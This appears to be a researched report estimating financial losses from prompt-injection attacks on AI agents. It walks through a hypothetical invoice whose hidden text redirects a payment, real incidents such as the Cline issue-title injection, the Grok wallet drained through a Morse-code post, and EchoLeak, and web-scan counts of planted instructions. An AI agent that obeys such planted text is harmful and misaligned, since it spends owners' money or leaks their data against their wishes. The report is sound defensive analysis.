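# Potential losses from widespread prompt-injection attacks on AI agents

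## What an agentic prompt-injection attack is and what counts as a loss

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. Anyone who can get an agent to read a few sentences may therefore be able to act with the permissions of the agent's owner, for example to spend the owner's money or read the owner's mail.

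Losses from widespread prompt-injection attacks would depend on how many agents are in use, how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much is lost each time they do. Figures for these four quantities are easy to confuse, so the definitions come first.

### Agents and injections

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in a submission to the US government. The company's working definition is a system that can determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent works in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question in one pass. The agent takes in the task, fetches information, chooses a next step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and repeats the process. Each result comes back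 to the model as more text, which somebody other than the user may have written.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST (2025)) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system, such as a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The user is often the victim, and never sees the planted text.

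Neither is quite the same as jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people confuse it with jailbreaking. He points out that a developer who thinks the danger is an embarrassing answer will see no reason to worry about a customer's mailbox.

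### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the form's values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate input for commands. The operator's rules, the user's request and the fetched web page all arrive in one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next.

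Developers label the parts of that sequence by source. To test what the labels achieve, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of several models to detect whether a model was treating a passage as the user's words, a tool's output or its own reasoning. The training passages differed only in their labels, so the classifiers could learn only from those. Yet when text labelled as tool output sounded like a user's request, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's. Style and label affect the same signal inside the model, and style tends to have the stronger effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes, from an engineering perspective, that labels, delimiters and warnings help but don't create a hard security boundary.

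All this concerns guarantees and doesn't establish how often defenses fail. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). It also wrote in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the data-stealing attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. These statements are compatible, because a model could refuse 999 out of 1,000 planted instructions and there would still be no guarantee that it would refuse the next one.

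Estimating losses requires knowing how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a stated test in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Ye and colleagues argue that much of today's resistance comes from recognising familiar attacks. If so, a low success rate against old wording is weak evidence that agents will resist new wording.

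### A poisoned invoice

The owner of a hypothetical joinery with twelve employees gives an AI assistant access to the accounts mailbox and the business bank account, with a standing instruction to pay any invoice that matches an order.

An attacker finds out who supplies the joinery's timber and emails the joinery a $5,000 invoice in that supplier's name. The invoice also contains text that a person would not notice, meant for whatever software handles it. The text is made to look like an office note saying that the supplier has changed banks and the payment should go to the new account.

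The assistant opens the email and converts the document to text, which makes the hidden passage look like every other line. It searches the order records and finds a timber order for about the invoiced amount. The model receives the owner's instruction and the attacker's note in the same sequence of text. The note reads like something the office would write, and the model follows it. The assistant enters the new account number and calls the payment tool. The bank receives valid credentials and pays. The assistant gets a success message and files the invoice as settled. Nobody at the joinery discovers the fraud until the real supplier asks for its money three weeks later.

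Every component accepted the payment, although the owner never authorised it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses an invoice workflow to explain that an agent's access to a payment system does not show that a given payment was part of its task.

If a human clerk had fallen for the visible part of the same invoice, the loss would be ordinary payment fraud. The two can be hard to distinguish because, as OpenAI finds, the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. A firm that lost $5,000 to such an injection might well record it as fraud without mentioning an AI agent. The assistant might also have paid the wrong supplier because it misread the invoice. Anthropic treats harmful actions by an uncompromised agent separately, and an estimate of injection losses should exclude them even when the sum lost is the same.

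### What sets the size of the damage

How much damage a prompt-injection attack could do through the joinery's assistant depends on what the assistant reads, what it can access, and what it is allowed to do without approval.

If the agent read mail only from known suppliers, the stranger's invoice would never have entered the sequence, though an invoice from a supplier's hijacked mailbox still would. The agent's reach determines the maximum loss. David C puts the impact of an injection at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the joinery, that means the balance of the bank account and everything in the mailbox. Approval determines how much of that an attacker can get to before a person looks.

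Security writers have turned these facts into design rules. Willison warns against the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. That rule addresses data theft, but an attacker can cause a fraudulent bank transfer without extracting any secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Under this rule, an agent should not run without human supervision or some equally reliable check if it needs all three of the following in one session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally.

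OpenAI adds a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision. Suppose the joinery lets its assistant make up to twenty payments a day, of up to $500 each, without approval. The maximum completed effect is then $10,000 a day, although the owner probably thinks of the limit as $500.

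Approval is an imperfect safeguard. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and a check on outgoing messages does nothing about what the agent has already read. Anthropic also observes that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the efficiency benefit. Deployers therefore always have a reason to loosen the third constraint, and loosening it increases the possible damage per attack.

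### Kinds of loss and who bears them

Losses can fall on an agent's user, its deployer or its developer, and on outsiders whose data the agent can reach, such as the joinery's customers. The user is the person the agent acts for, such as a programmer working with a coding agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. The developer is the firm that built the agent or the model it runs on. The joinery's owner is both user and deployer, as is common in small firms.

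| Kind of loss | Example | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | The assistant pays $5,000 into the attacker's account. | The user of a personal agent; the deployer of a business one |
| Stolen data | The assistant forwards the customer correspondence to an outsider. | The people whose data it is, then the deployer |
| Destroyed data or work | A coding agent deletes files that nobody had backed up. | The user or deployer who owned the work |
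| Interrupted business | The firm switches its agents off and handles invoices by hand for a week. | The deployer |
| Investigation and repair | Specialists trace what the agent read and sent, and replace its passwords. | The deployer; the developer for flaws in the product |
| Legal liability | Customers sue over leaked bank details. | The deployer first, sometimes the developer |
| Lost trust | Clients leave, and other firms put off buying agents. | The deployer and the developer |

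The last column is a rough guide, since contracts, refunds and court rulings shift losses between parties. OpenAI states that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, a position that favors OpenAI as a developer. Developers also lose sales when security concerns lead customers to postpone purchases, and these losses don't appear in any victim's accounts. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a US government inquiry widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to the adoption of agents.

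When the rows are added up, each loss should count only once. If a bank refunds the joinery's $5,000, the bank bears the loss instead, but the total stays the same. Stolen data has no price of its own, so its cost comes from the fraud, legal claims and lost business that follow. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard for analysing risk, calls the direct damage primary loss. Secondary loss comes when customers, regulators or others react against the organisation that was hit. For the joinery, the missing $5,000 is a primary loss, and a lawsuit over leaked letters would be a secondary loss, possibly a far larger one.

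### Counting attacks and pricing them

A loss event is an attack that leaves someone worse off. Under the Open Group's standard, a hacker's failed attack on a web server is a threat event but not a loss event. Security researchers ordinarily use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that someone could exploit, though the standard uses it for the probability that an attempt becomes a loss. No money is stolen through a flaw until someone exploits it. Researchers' demonstrations belong with the flaws because they prove that an attack is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

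A hypothetical example shows why it matters to distinguish attempts, successful attacks and loss events. Suppose attackers send 10,000 copies of the poisoned invoice in a year. Mail filters stop 8,000. Agents read the other 2,000 and follow the planted text in 40 cases, an attack success rate of 2%. Approval rules or banks block 25 of those payments, which leaves 15 loss events of $5,000 each, or $75,000. Multiplying all 10,000 attempts by $5,000 would put the loss at $50 million.

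Losses can also be undercounted. The theft of a mailbox may never be discovered, and The Open Group notes that many organisations do not measure their losses, or count only the items that are easy to measure, such as staff hours.

Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, here 15 a year. Severity is what each one costs. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the expected loss, the average to plan for over many such years:

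expected loss = loss events per year × average cost per loss event

The frequency of successful attacks depends on attackers as much as on models. The standard breaks it down into how often an attacker encounters a target, how likely the attacker is to act, and how likely the act is to succeed. Whether an attacker acts depends on the expected gain, the effort and the risk of getting caught. In March 2026 Anthropic judged that most attackers could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from targeting agents, and expected that to change as agents gained access to more valuable things. A frequency measured in a year with few attacks may therefore be a poor guide to later years.

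According to The Open Group, most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. Suppose the assistant at one of the 15 firms also sent out the customer files, and that firm lost $1 million in total. The year's losses would then rise from $75,000 to $1.07 million, and the average loss per firm from $5,000 to about $71,000, an amount none of the firms lost. The loss in such rare worst cases is called tail loss, and the average hides it.

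### Two shapes of a widespread attack

Attacks on agents could become widespread in two ways. In a common-cause attack, a single injection or flaw compromises many agents at about the same time. In a diffuse wave, unconnected attackers carry out many different, mostly small attacks whose losses add up to a large total.

A single cause could plausibly lead to losses across many agents because agents share components. NIST notes that a small number of models support a wide range of applications, so a weakness in one model can affect many applications. It also notes that some attacks devised against one model work on others, and it describes self-spreading injections, such as an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

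Independent attacks and attacks through a shared flaw can have the same expected loss but very different risks. Imagine 100,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $5,000. If the attacks are independent, about 1,000 firms lose money each year and the total is close to $5 million. In nineteen years out of twenty, it falls between roughly $4.7 million and $5.3 million. Suppose instead that all the firms share a single flaw, with a 1% chance per year that someone exploits it and every firm loses $5,000. The average is again $5 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining year the firms lose $500 million in total. Insurers call this accumulation risk, where one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Each firm faces the same risk in both cases, so firm-by-firm estimates can't be used to tell them apart.

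Real attacks may not fit neatly into either pattern. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found planted instructions on websites whose owners had different aims, from protecting their content to manipulating reputations, which looks like a diffuse wave. Yet 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. Unconnected attackers can copy the same wording, so a model update that accidentally weakened resistance to a popular template would make many separate attacks succeed at once.

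## What reported incidents have cost so far

Very few of the reported attacks on AI agents have a known financial loss. The best-documented theft was of about $175,000, most of which the thief returned. The high numbers in news coverage usually measure something other than money lost, such as downloads of a package, accounts at risk, or a flaw's severity on a ten-point scale. In several well-known cases, it is doubtful that prompt injection was the cause.

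### Developers: the altered Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a separate AI agent to the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The new agent sorted "issues", which are public bug reports from users. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands on its host machine. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that led the agent to run the attacker's code, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary storage with the process that built Cline's nightly releases, and that process held the credentials for publishing Cline to its users.

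In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) says he reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the sorting agent within half an hour. It then began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

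The altered version installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the computer of anyone who updated. Cline compared the package with the previous release file by file and found no other change except the version number.

Particle News' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, gives about 418,000 downloads a month for Cline overall. Neither source is strong, but the figures are consistent, since 418,000 a month is about 580 an hour, or 4,600 in eight hours. The attacker seems to have reached whoever installed Cline that morning, so the exposure depended on how long the package stayed available. A week would have meant close to 100,000 downloads, though fewer people would have been affected because automated build systems download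 the same package repeatedly.

Cline gives no figure for the cost. As a rough estimate, if 2,000 developers each spent fifteen minutes checking their machines and removing OpenClaw, and their time costs $80 an hour, the cleanup cost them $40,000 in total. The company also audited eight weeks of releases across four distribution channels and turned to outside security firms for further audits, which could easily have cost more than that.

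The damage stayed small mainly because whoever held the token did little with it. Eight hours would have been enough to copy passwords and source code from thousands of machines. Even worse damage was possible earlier, because Khan found that an attacker could use the same route to steal the credentials for Cline's code-editor extension. The extension had more than 5 million installs and updates itself on machines where the developer allows it. Khan also saw signs in Cline's build records that somebody had tampered with the release process between January 31 and February 3. Cline did not replace the extension's credentials until February 9, so for about a week a stranger may have been able to send an update to a large share of those users. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release in that period.

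The token thief probably got in by prompt injection, though this is not proven. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious path but writes that the entry point is unclear. Even first-hand statements in this case need checking. On February 11 Cline told Khan that it had revoked every old publishing token, but six days later it had to correct itself.

### Worms that touch coding agents

In February 2026 the security firm Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign of at least 19 malicious npm packages that stole credentials as ordinary malware does. One component also used prompt injection by adding a fake tool to the victim's coding agents, with instructions in the tool's description to collect keys and pass them on. But by the time an agent read those instructions, the attacker was already running code on the same machine and could take most of the keys directly. An estimate of injection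 losses should include only what the malware could not have stolen without the agent's help, and nobody has published that figure.

The Shai-Hulud worms are harder to classify. Since September 2025 they have spread through npm by stealing developers' tokens and publishing infected versions of their packages. Some versions of the worm also write to the configuration files of coding agents. This is prompt injection if the worm writes instructions for the model to follow, but not if it writes a command that the agent's software runs automatically at startup, because the model plays no part in running it. An attack that would still work if the model ignored all planted text should not be counted as prompt injection.

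By this test, much of the damage from Shai-Hulud falls outside the subject, but it gives an idea of what Cline escaped. Trust Wallet, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, traced the theft of about $8.5 million from its users in December 2025 to credentials that a Shai-Hulud worm had exposed. The thieves used them to publish a malicious update to the company's browser extension. Cline's attacker also had a stolen credential and a popular product to target. Not all programmers keep cryptocurrency on their machines, so the Trust Wallet figure can't be used to estimate what the Cline attack could have cost, but a malicious update can clearly cost millions of dollars within days.

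### Users: the Grok wallet

Bankr is a trading bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to typed commands, including those in public posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the one belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In early May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to decode it. Grok's public reply contained an order to Bankr, which then sent 3 billion units of DRB, a small cryptocurrency, from Grok's wallet to the attacker. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had first given the wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions.

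Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies so that one model couldn't pass an injection to another, but that this safeguard was left out when the bot was rewritten.

The public ledger records how many tokens moved, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* cites the transaction. Their dollar value is less certain. The security firm SlowMist valued them at $174,570, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, while CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. These are all paper values, because selling 3 billion units of a thinly traded token would push its price down.

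Most of the stolen $174,000 was returned. Bankr's founder said 80% was returned, and AMBCrypto mentions estimates of up to 88%, which leaves between $21,000 and $35,000 missing. Some reports describe the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders rejected that description and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. A more careful thief would have kept everything, so this recovery rate is a poor guide to future cases.

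The cause is less well documented than the amount. The attacker's post is gone, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The account of the Morse code comes from other people's posts and from statements by the parties, including one from Grok. A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. The victim's identity is also unclear. Bankr said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so this was not a typical case of a user losing savings.

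### Other wallet thefts

Ultra Lab's *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* (2026) checks the original sources for six incidents, including the Morse code theft. The stated losses total about $908,000, but closer examination does not support most of that figure.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about $106,000 in March 2025 after an attacker got into its operators' control dashboard and queued two payment instructions. Ultra Lab classes this as an access compromise, since someone with a working login doesn't need to trick the model. Freysa, a game that invited players to talk an agent into releasing its funds, paid out another $47,000 when a player succeeded on the 482nd attempt. The organisers had always intended that money as a prize.

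Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency, accounts for $250,000 of the reported losses. In February 2026, a user told it a sad story about an uncle and asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network. The agent sent him about 52 million of its own tokens. The story may have persuaded it to send something, but the amount apparently resulted from a scaling error in how it handled numbers. The tokens were worth $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $441,000 some days later, but the user sold them for around $40,000, so a database could record any of these three figures as the loss.

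That leaves two thefts from the same Grok wallet and a demonstration by researchers from Princeton and the Sentient Foundation, who used a test network and took no one's money. The earlier theft, in March 2025, reportedly cost $330,000. Ultra Lab found only second-hand accounts of it, which describe the method as "social engineering" and give no further technical detail. Excluding that theft reduces the $908,000 to the $175,000 taken in the Morse code theft, or about $35,000 after the refund. If the earlier theft was a genuine injection, the unrecovered total is about $365,000, roughly ten times as much.

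Bankr had further trouble in May 2026. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, the company confirmed that 14 wallets had been breached and promised to reimburse their owners in full. It was still investigating, and the attacker could have used stolen keys instead of prompt injection, so these losses do not belong in the total without better evidence.

### Users: the Instagram accounts

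The case with the most identified victims is also one of the hardest to classify. Around the end of May 2026, people shared instructions on Telegram for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Meta later told Maine's attorney general that the incident had affected 20,225 people, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher count, but Meta's formal filing is the better source.

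Many reports described the attackers as tricking a chatbot. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, instead attributes the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" between April 17 and May 31. How to classify the incident depends on which description is right. If the attackers had to get the assistant to break a rule, this was direct prompt injection. If the recovery tool failed to check that an email address belonged to the account holder, the assistant worked normally but used a faulty tool, and a web form with the same fault would have been just as dangerous. TechRadar's account mentions unassociated email addresses, which fits a faulty tool better. Meta has an interest in that explanation, since a bug sounds easier to fix than an assistant that can be tricked.

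None of these reports includes a financial estimate of the damage. Some account owners probably lost an hour and worried a little, while a small business that sells through Instagram could have lost much more. Multiplying 20,225 by an average cost per account would give a large total, but it would depend almost entirely on a guess about the average and on a disputed classification.

### Businesses: serious flaws without a known bill

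Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. In June 2025 the security research group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. By sending a single email, an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential material without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

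Three months later Noma Security disclosed a comparable flaw, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for sales and customer-service agents. A stranger could enter instructions in a company's online contact form, and an agent that later processed the entry could send customer records to an outside address. Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce responded by restricting the addresses its agents can send data to.

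Neither flaw has a known victim or an estimated financial loss. The scores measure how bad an exploit would be and how easily an attacker could carry it out, not how many attackers tried. Both products hold the kind of data that makes breaches expensive, so the flaws are good evidence of how severe an attack could be, though like other researchers' demonstrations they show little about how often attacks happen.

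A more recent case involved real customers of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. At the start of December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to run routine queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, a long block of English text addressed to the agent replaced the ordinary results in some replies, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text requested the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and list of tools, but the developer sent none of this information.

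Alibaba Cloud said that heavy use through an agent had triggered the text, which was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop returning prompts as countermeasures. Its explanation doesn't quite match the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered the text if it carried the tool's exact identifying string. Another forum user could not reproduce the behavior. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the security researcher James Kettle had published the same text shortly before, after a target in a private bug-bounty programme fed it to his AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two incidents.

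Whatever the motive, a supplier tried to get its customers' agents to hand over information the customers had not agreed to share. The information would have been more useful for planning a later attack than for direct theft. There is no evidence that any agent complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

### What case reports miss

The Alibaba case came to light because the developer's agent failed to get what it requested. According to Cornelißen, the text said that an agent could continue with its requests after sending the data. An agent that complied might have sent the details, finished its task and reported success, leaving its owner no reason to check the logs. Case reports therefore tend to miss the most successful attacks. Cline's build records contained suspicious failures for days, and the person who noticed them was an outsider who checked regularly.

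Victims who notice a loss may blame something other than prompt injection. The joinery, for example, might record its poisoned invoice as ordinary fraud. Logs that could show an agent's role may be gone by the time anyone investigates, as the attacker's post was in the Grok case. Some losses are also wrongly attributed to prompt injection. The AIXBT theft appears in collections of prompt-injection incidents, although the intruder used the operators' dashboard.

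Other cases stay unreported because they are settled privately. A company that refunds a customer has little reason to publish the details, and the customer has little reason to complain. Bankr's negotiations with the attacker became known because the theft took place publicly on X. A similar theft from a firm's bank account could end in a refund and a confidentiality clause, and would then not appear in any incident database.

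Reported losses are also skewed toward incidents that are easy to price or attract publicity. Every case above with a stated sum stolen involves cryptocurrency, where public ledgers record each transfer and anyone can look up a token's price. A stolen mailbox has no such price. An attack that uses Morse code is also more newsworthy than one that changes an account number. The average loss in these cases mostly reflects experimental trading bots, so it would be a bad guide to what an injection might cost a hospital or an accounting firm.

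One theft can also look like several when reports disagree on the amount. Headlines put the Morse code transfer at $150,000, $174,000 and $200,000, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, had to group such articles under one entry. The summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) is AI-generated. Many other accounts come from firms that sell protection. Ultra Lab is open about this interest and concludes that its scanner alone would not have prevented any of the six incidents, which makes its sorting of the cases easier to trust.

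Attempted attacks inflate the apparent total because they are easy to find and easy to mistake for losses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, but no money is lost until an agent pays. Mislabelled cases also inflate the total, while unnoticed failures and private settlements reduce it. Ultra Lab's six incidents give some idea of how large the inflation can be, but nobody has measured how many losses stay hidden.

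### The incidents compared

The table gives a sum only where a report states one. "None published" means the cost is unknown and may be well above zero.

| Incident | Exposure | Confirmed loss | Prompt injection? | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline package, February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads | None published | Probably | Good on events: company post-mortem and researcher's timeline. Weak on download counts |
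| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | At least 19 malicious packages; number of victims unknown | None published | In part | Security firm's technical analysis |
| Grok wallet, May 2026 | One wallet | About $174,000 taken, $21,000 to $35,000 of it not returned | Yes, by the parties' accounts | Good on the tokens taken: public ledger. Weaker on the cause and the refund |
| Grok wallet, March 2025 | One wallet | None confirmed; $330,000 reported | Unclear | Second-hand only |
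| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | One wallet | $250,000 on paper; about $40,000 when sold | In part; a software fault set the size | Builder's admission and press reports |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | One wallet | About $106,000 | No | Operators' statement, reported second-hand |
| Instagram accounts, April–May 2026 | 20,225 people | None published | Doubtful | Good on numbers: company's filing. Disputed on the cause |
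| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Copilot customers; number unknown | None known | Yes, as a demonstration | Researchers' disclosure and vendor's statement |
| Agentforce flaw, September 2025 | Customers using the affected contact form; number unknown | None known | Yes, as a demonstration | Researchers' disclosure and vendor's fix |
| Alibaba Cloud prompts, December 2026 | Users of the command-line tool; number unknown | None known | Yes, as an attempt | One developer's tests and the company's statement |

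## How many attacks are found on the open web

Researchers scanning public web pages have found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems. Most are junk text, self-promotion or attempts by site owners to keep bots away. These scans count planted text rather than tracing known losses to their cause, as incident reports do, and none of them documents a real user's agent losing money or data.

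### How the counting works

Most of the scans use Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Researchers search a snapshot for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. In a study published in April 2026, Google found that a simple search mostly turns up articles about prompt injection, because security blogs use the same phrases to explain the attack. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the results.

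Khodayari and Acharya searched for nearly 4,000 phrases and then sorted the matches, largely by hand and in groups of similar ones. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as injections, so an unchecked count would have been more than twice as high.

Security companies also draw on telemetry, the data that their products and monitoring systems send back. Telemetry can include pages that no archive holds, but companies rarely publish how many pages they examined. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 14.2% of the injections in its telemetry were meant to destroy data. This figure is a share of the injections Unit 42 found, so it can't be used to estimate how often an agent browsing the web would encounter an injection.

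### How rare injected pages are

Khodayari and Acharya give the most useful prevalence figure because they publish both the number of injections and the number of pages searched. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which is about 8 in every million pages and one in every 87,000 hosts.

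Their headline total of 15,387 is higher because they also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Those searches returned only machines whose text matched a suspicious phrase, so dividing the larger total by 1.2 billion would not give a rate. The extra cases are still useful for studying what the instructions are meant to do.

Even the page count overstates how many people write injections, because a site operator can put the same line on every page of a site. In the combined collection, one request for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Most of the rest were in job adverts, marketplace listings and other material that outsiders publish on a platform, while comments and similar user posts accounted for under 2%. An attacker who wants to reach agents through a site the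 agents already visit would probably have to post in one of these ways, and few people seem to have done so yet.

The injection rate is low among the 10,000 most visited domains and rises sharply beyond the top 100,000, although job boards and shopping sites are exceptions. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites should therefore encounter fewer than 8 injected pages per million, unless someone lures it to an obscure site.

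Later scans of narrower material also found few injections. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined headers, the lines a server sends before a page, which visitors never see. In 217 million responses, 7,959 sites had headers with text aimed at AI agents, but Andrews counted only 30 injection attempts. Her firm, Signals Corps, also checked 113,457 sites for injections in the files that site owners write for language models, and found two attempts.

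Khodayari and Acharya, by contrast, report 7,887 injections in headers. But their crawl was more than five times as large as Andrews's, and they found injections by site operators, in headers or anywhere else, on only 179 hosts. If Andrews counted each site once, the two results are closer than they look.

### What the instructions ask for

The table sorts the findings by intent. The counts come from Khodayari and Acharya's 15,387 injections, and the percentages come from Unit 42's telemetry. The two sets of categories match only roughly. An injection in the first set can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than the total. Another 2,632 injections had no clear purpose.

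| Purpose of the text | Count | Share of telemetry | Likely cost if an agent obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk output, including pranks | 8,469 | 28.6% | A useless answer |
| Keeping bots away or exposing them | 4,093 to protect content; 3,096 to expose bots | 8.1% | A failed task |
| Promotion in search results and reviews | 1,521 | 8.1% | Biased advice, or worse if the promoted site is a scam |
| Getting past automated moderation | No category | 9.5% | Fraud against people who see the advert |
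| Making the agent pay | No category | 6.2% | $3 to $5,000 in cases with a stated price |
| Harmful commands, such as deleting data | 157 | 14.2% | Lost files or databases |
| Stealing data | 13 | Not given | Possibly a data breach |

(Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for moderation instead of 9.5%, but the slices add up to roughly 100% only with the higher figure.)

Most of this text could not cause a large loss even if every agent obeyed it. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. Obeying it would ruin a summary or pollute training data, which is often what the site owner wants. Google found the same mixture in its scan: hidden requests for a change of tone, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, promotions for a business, and a trap page that never finishes loading. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to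 delete a user's files. Google concluded that most of these came from individual site authors who were experimenting or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Harmful commands make up 1% of Khodayari and Acharya's collection, whereas data destruction alone makes up 14.2% of Unit 42's. Part of the gap may come from the sources, since a security firm's telemetry probably contains more malicious sites than a general archive. Unit 42 also rates severity by the writer's apparent intent, because it has little information about which attacks work. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete. One of Unit 42's two destructive examples also tells bots to stop scraping the site, so the writer was probably an annoyed site owner.

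Theft attempts can be similarly ambiguous. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten cases that the security firm Forcepoint found on live sites. One contains a request for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden answer to a puzzle, so whoever wrote it may just have wanted to stop contestants from solving the puzzle with AI.

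### How often models followed the text

To test whether such text has any effect, Khodayari and Acharya took 100 distinct injections from their collection and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. The two closed-source models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did so in 5 of 800 runs.

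The format mattered because plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The overall rate was low partly because the fuller formats were too long for some models and about a quarter of the runs with full server responses ended in an error. The models had no tools in this test, so following an instruction meant something like answering in German, which is weak evidence of whether an agent would delete a file.

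If agents opened a billion pages picked at random from the crawl, roughly 8,000 of those pages would contain planted instructions. If 1.1% of the 8,000 contained harmful commands or attempts to steal data, as in the larger collection, that would be about 90 pages. At a compliance rate of 1.6%, one or two agents would obey. Including payment requests would raise this estimate, and agents do not choose pages at random. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, fewer than 200 agents would obey per billion pages, and many of those would lack the tools to do any damage.

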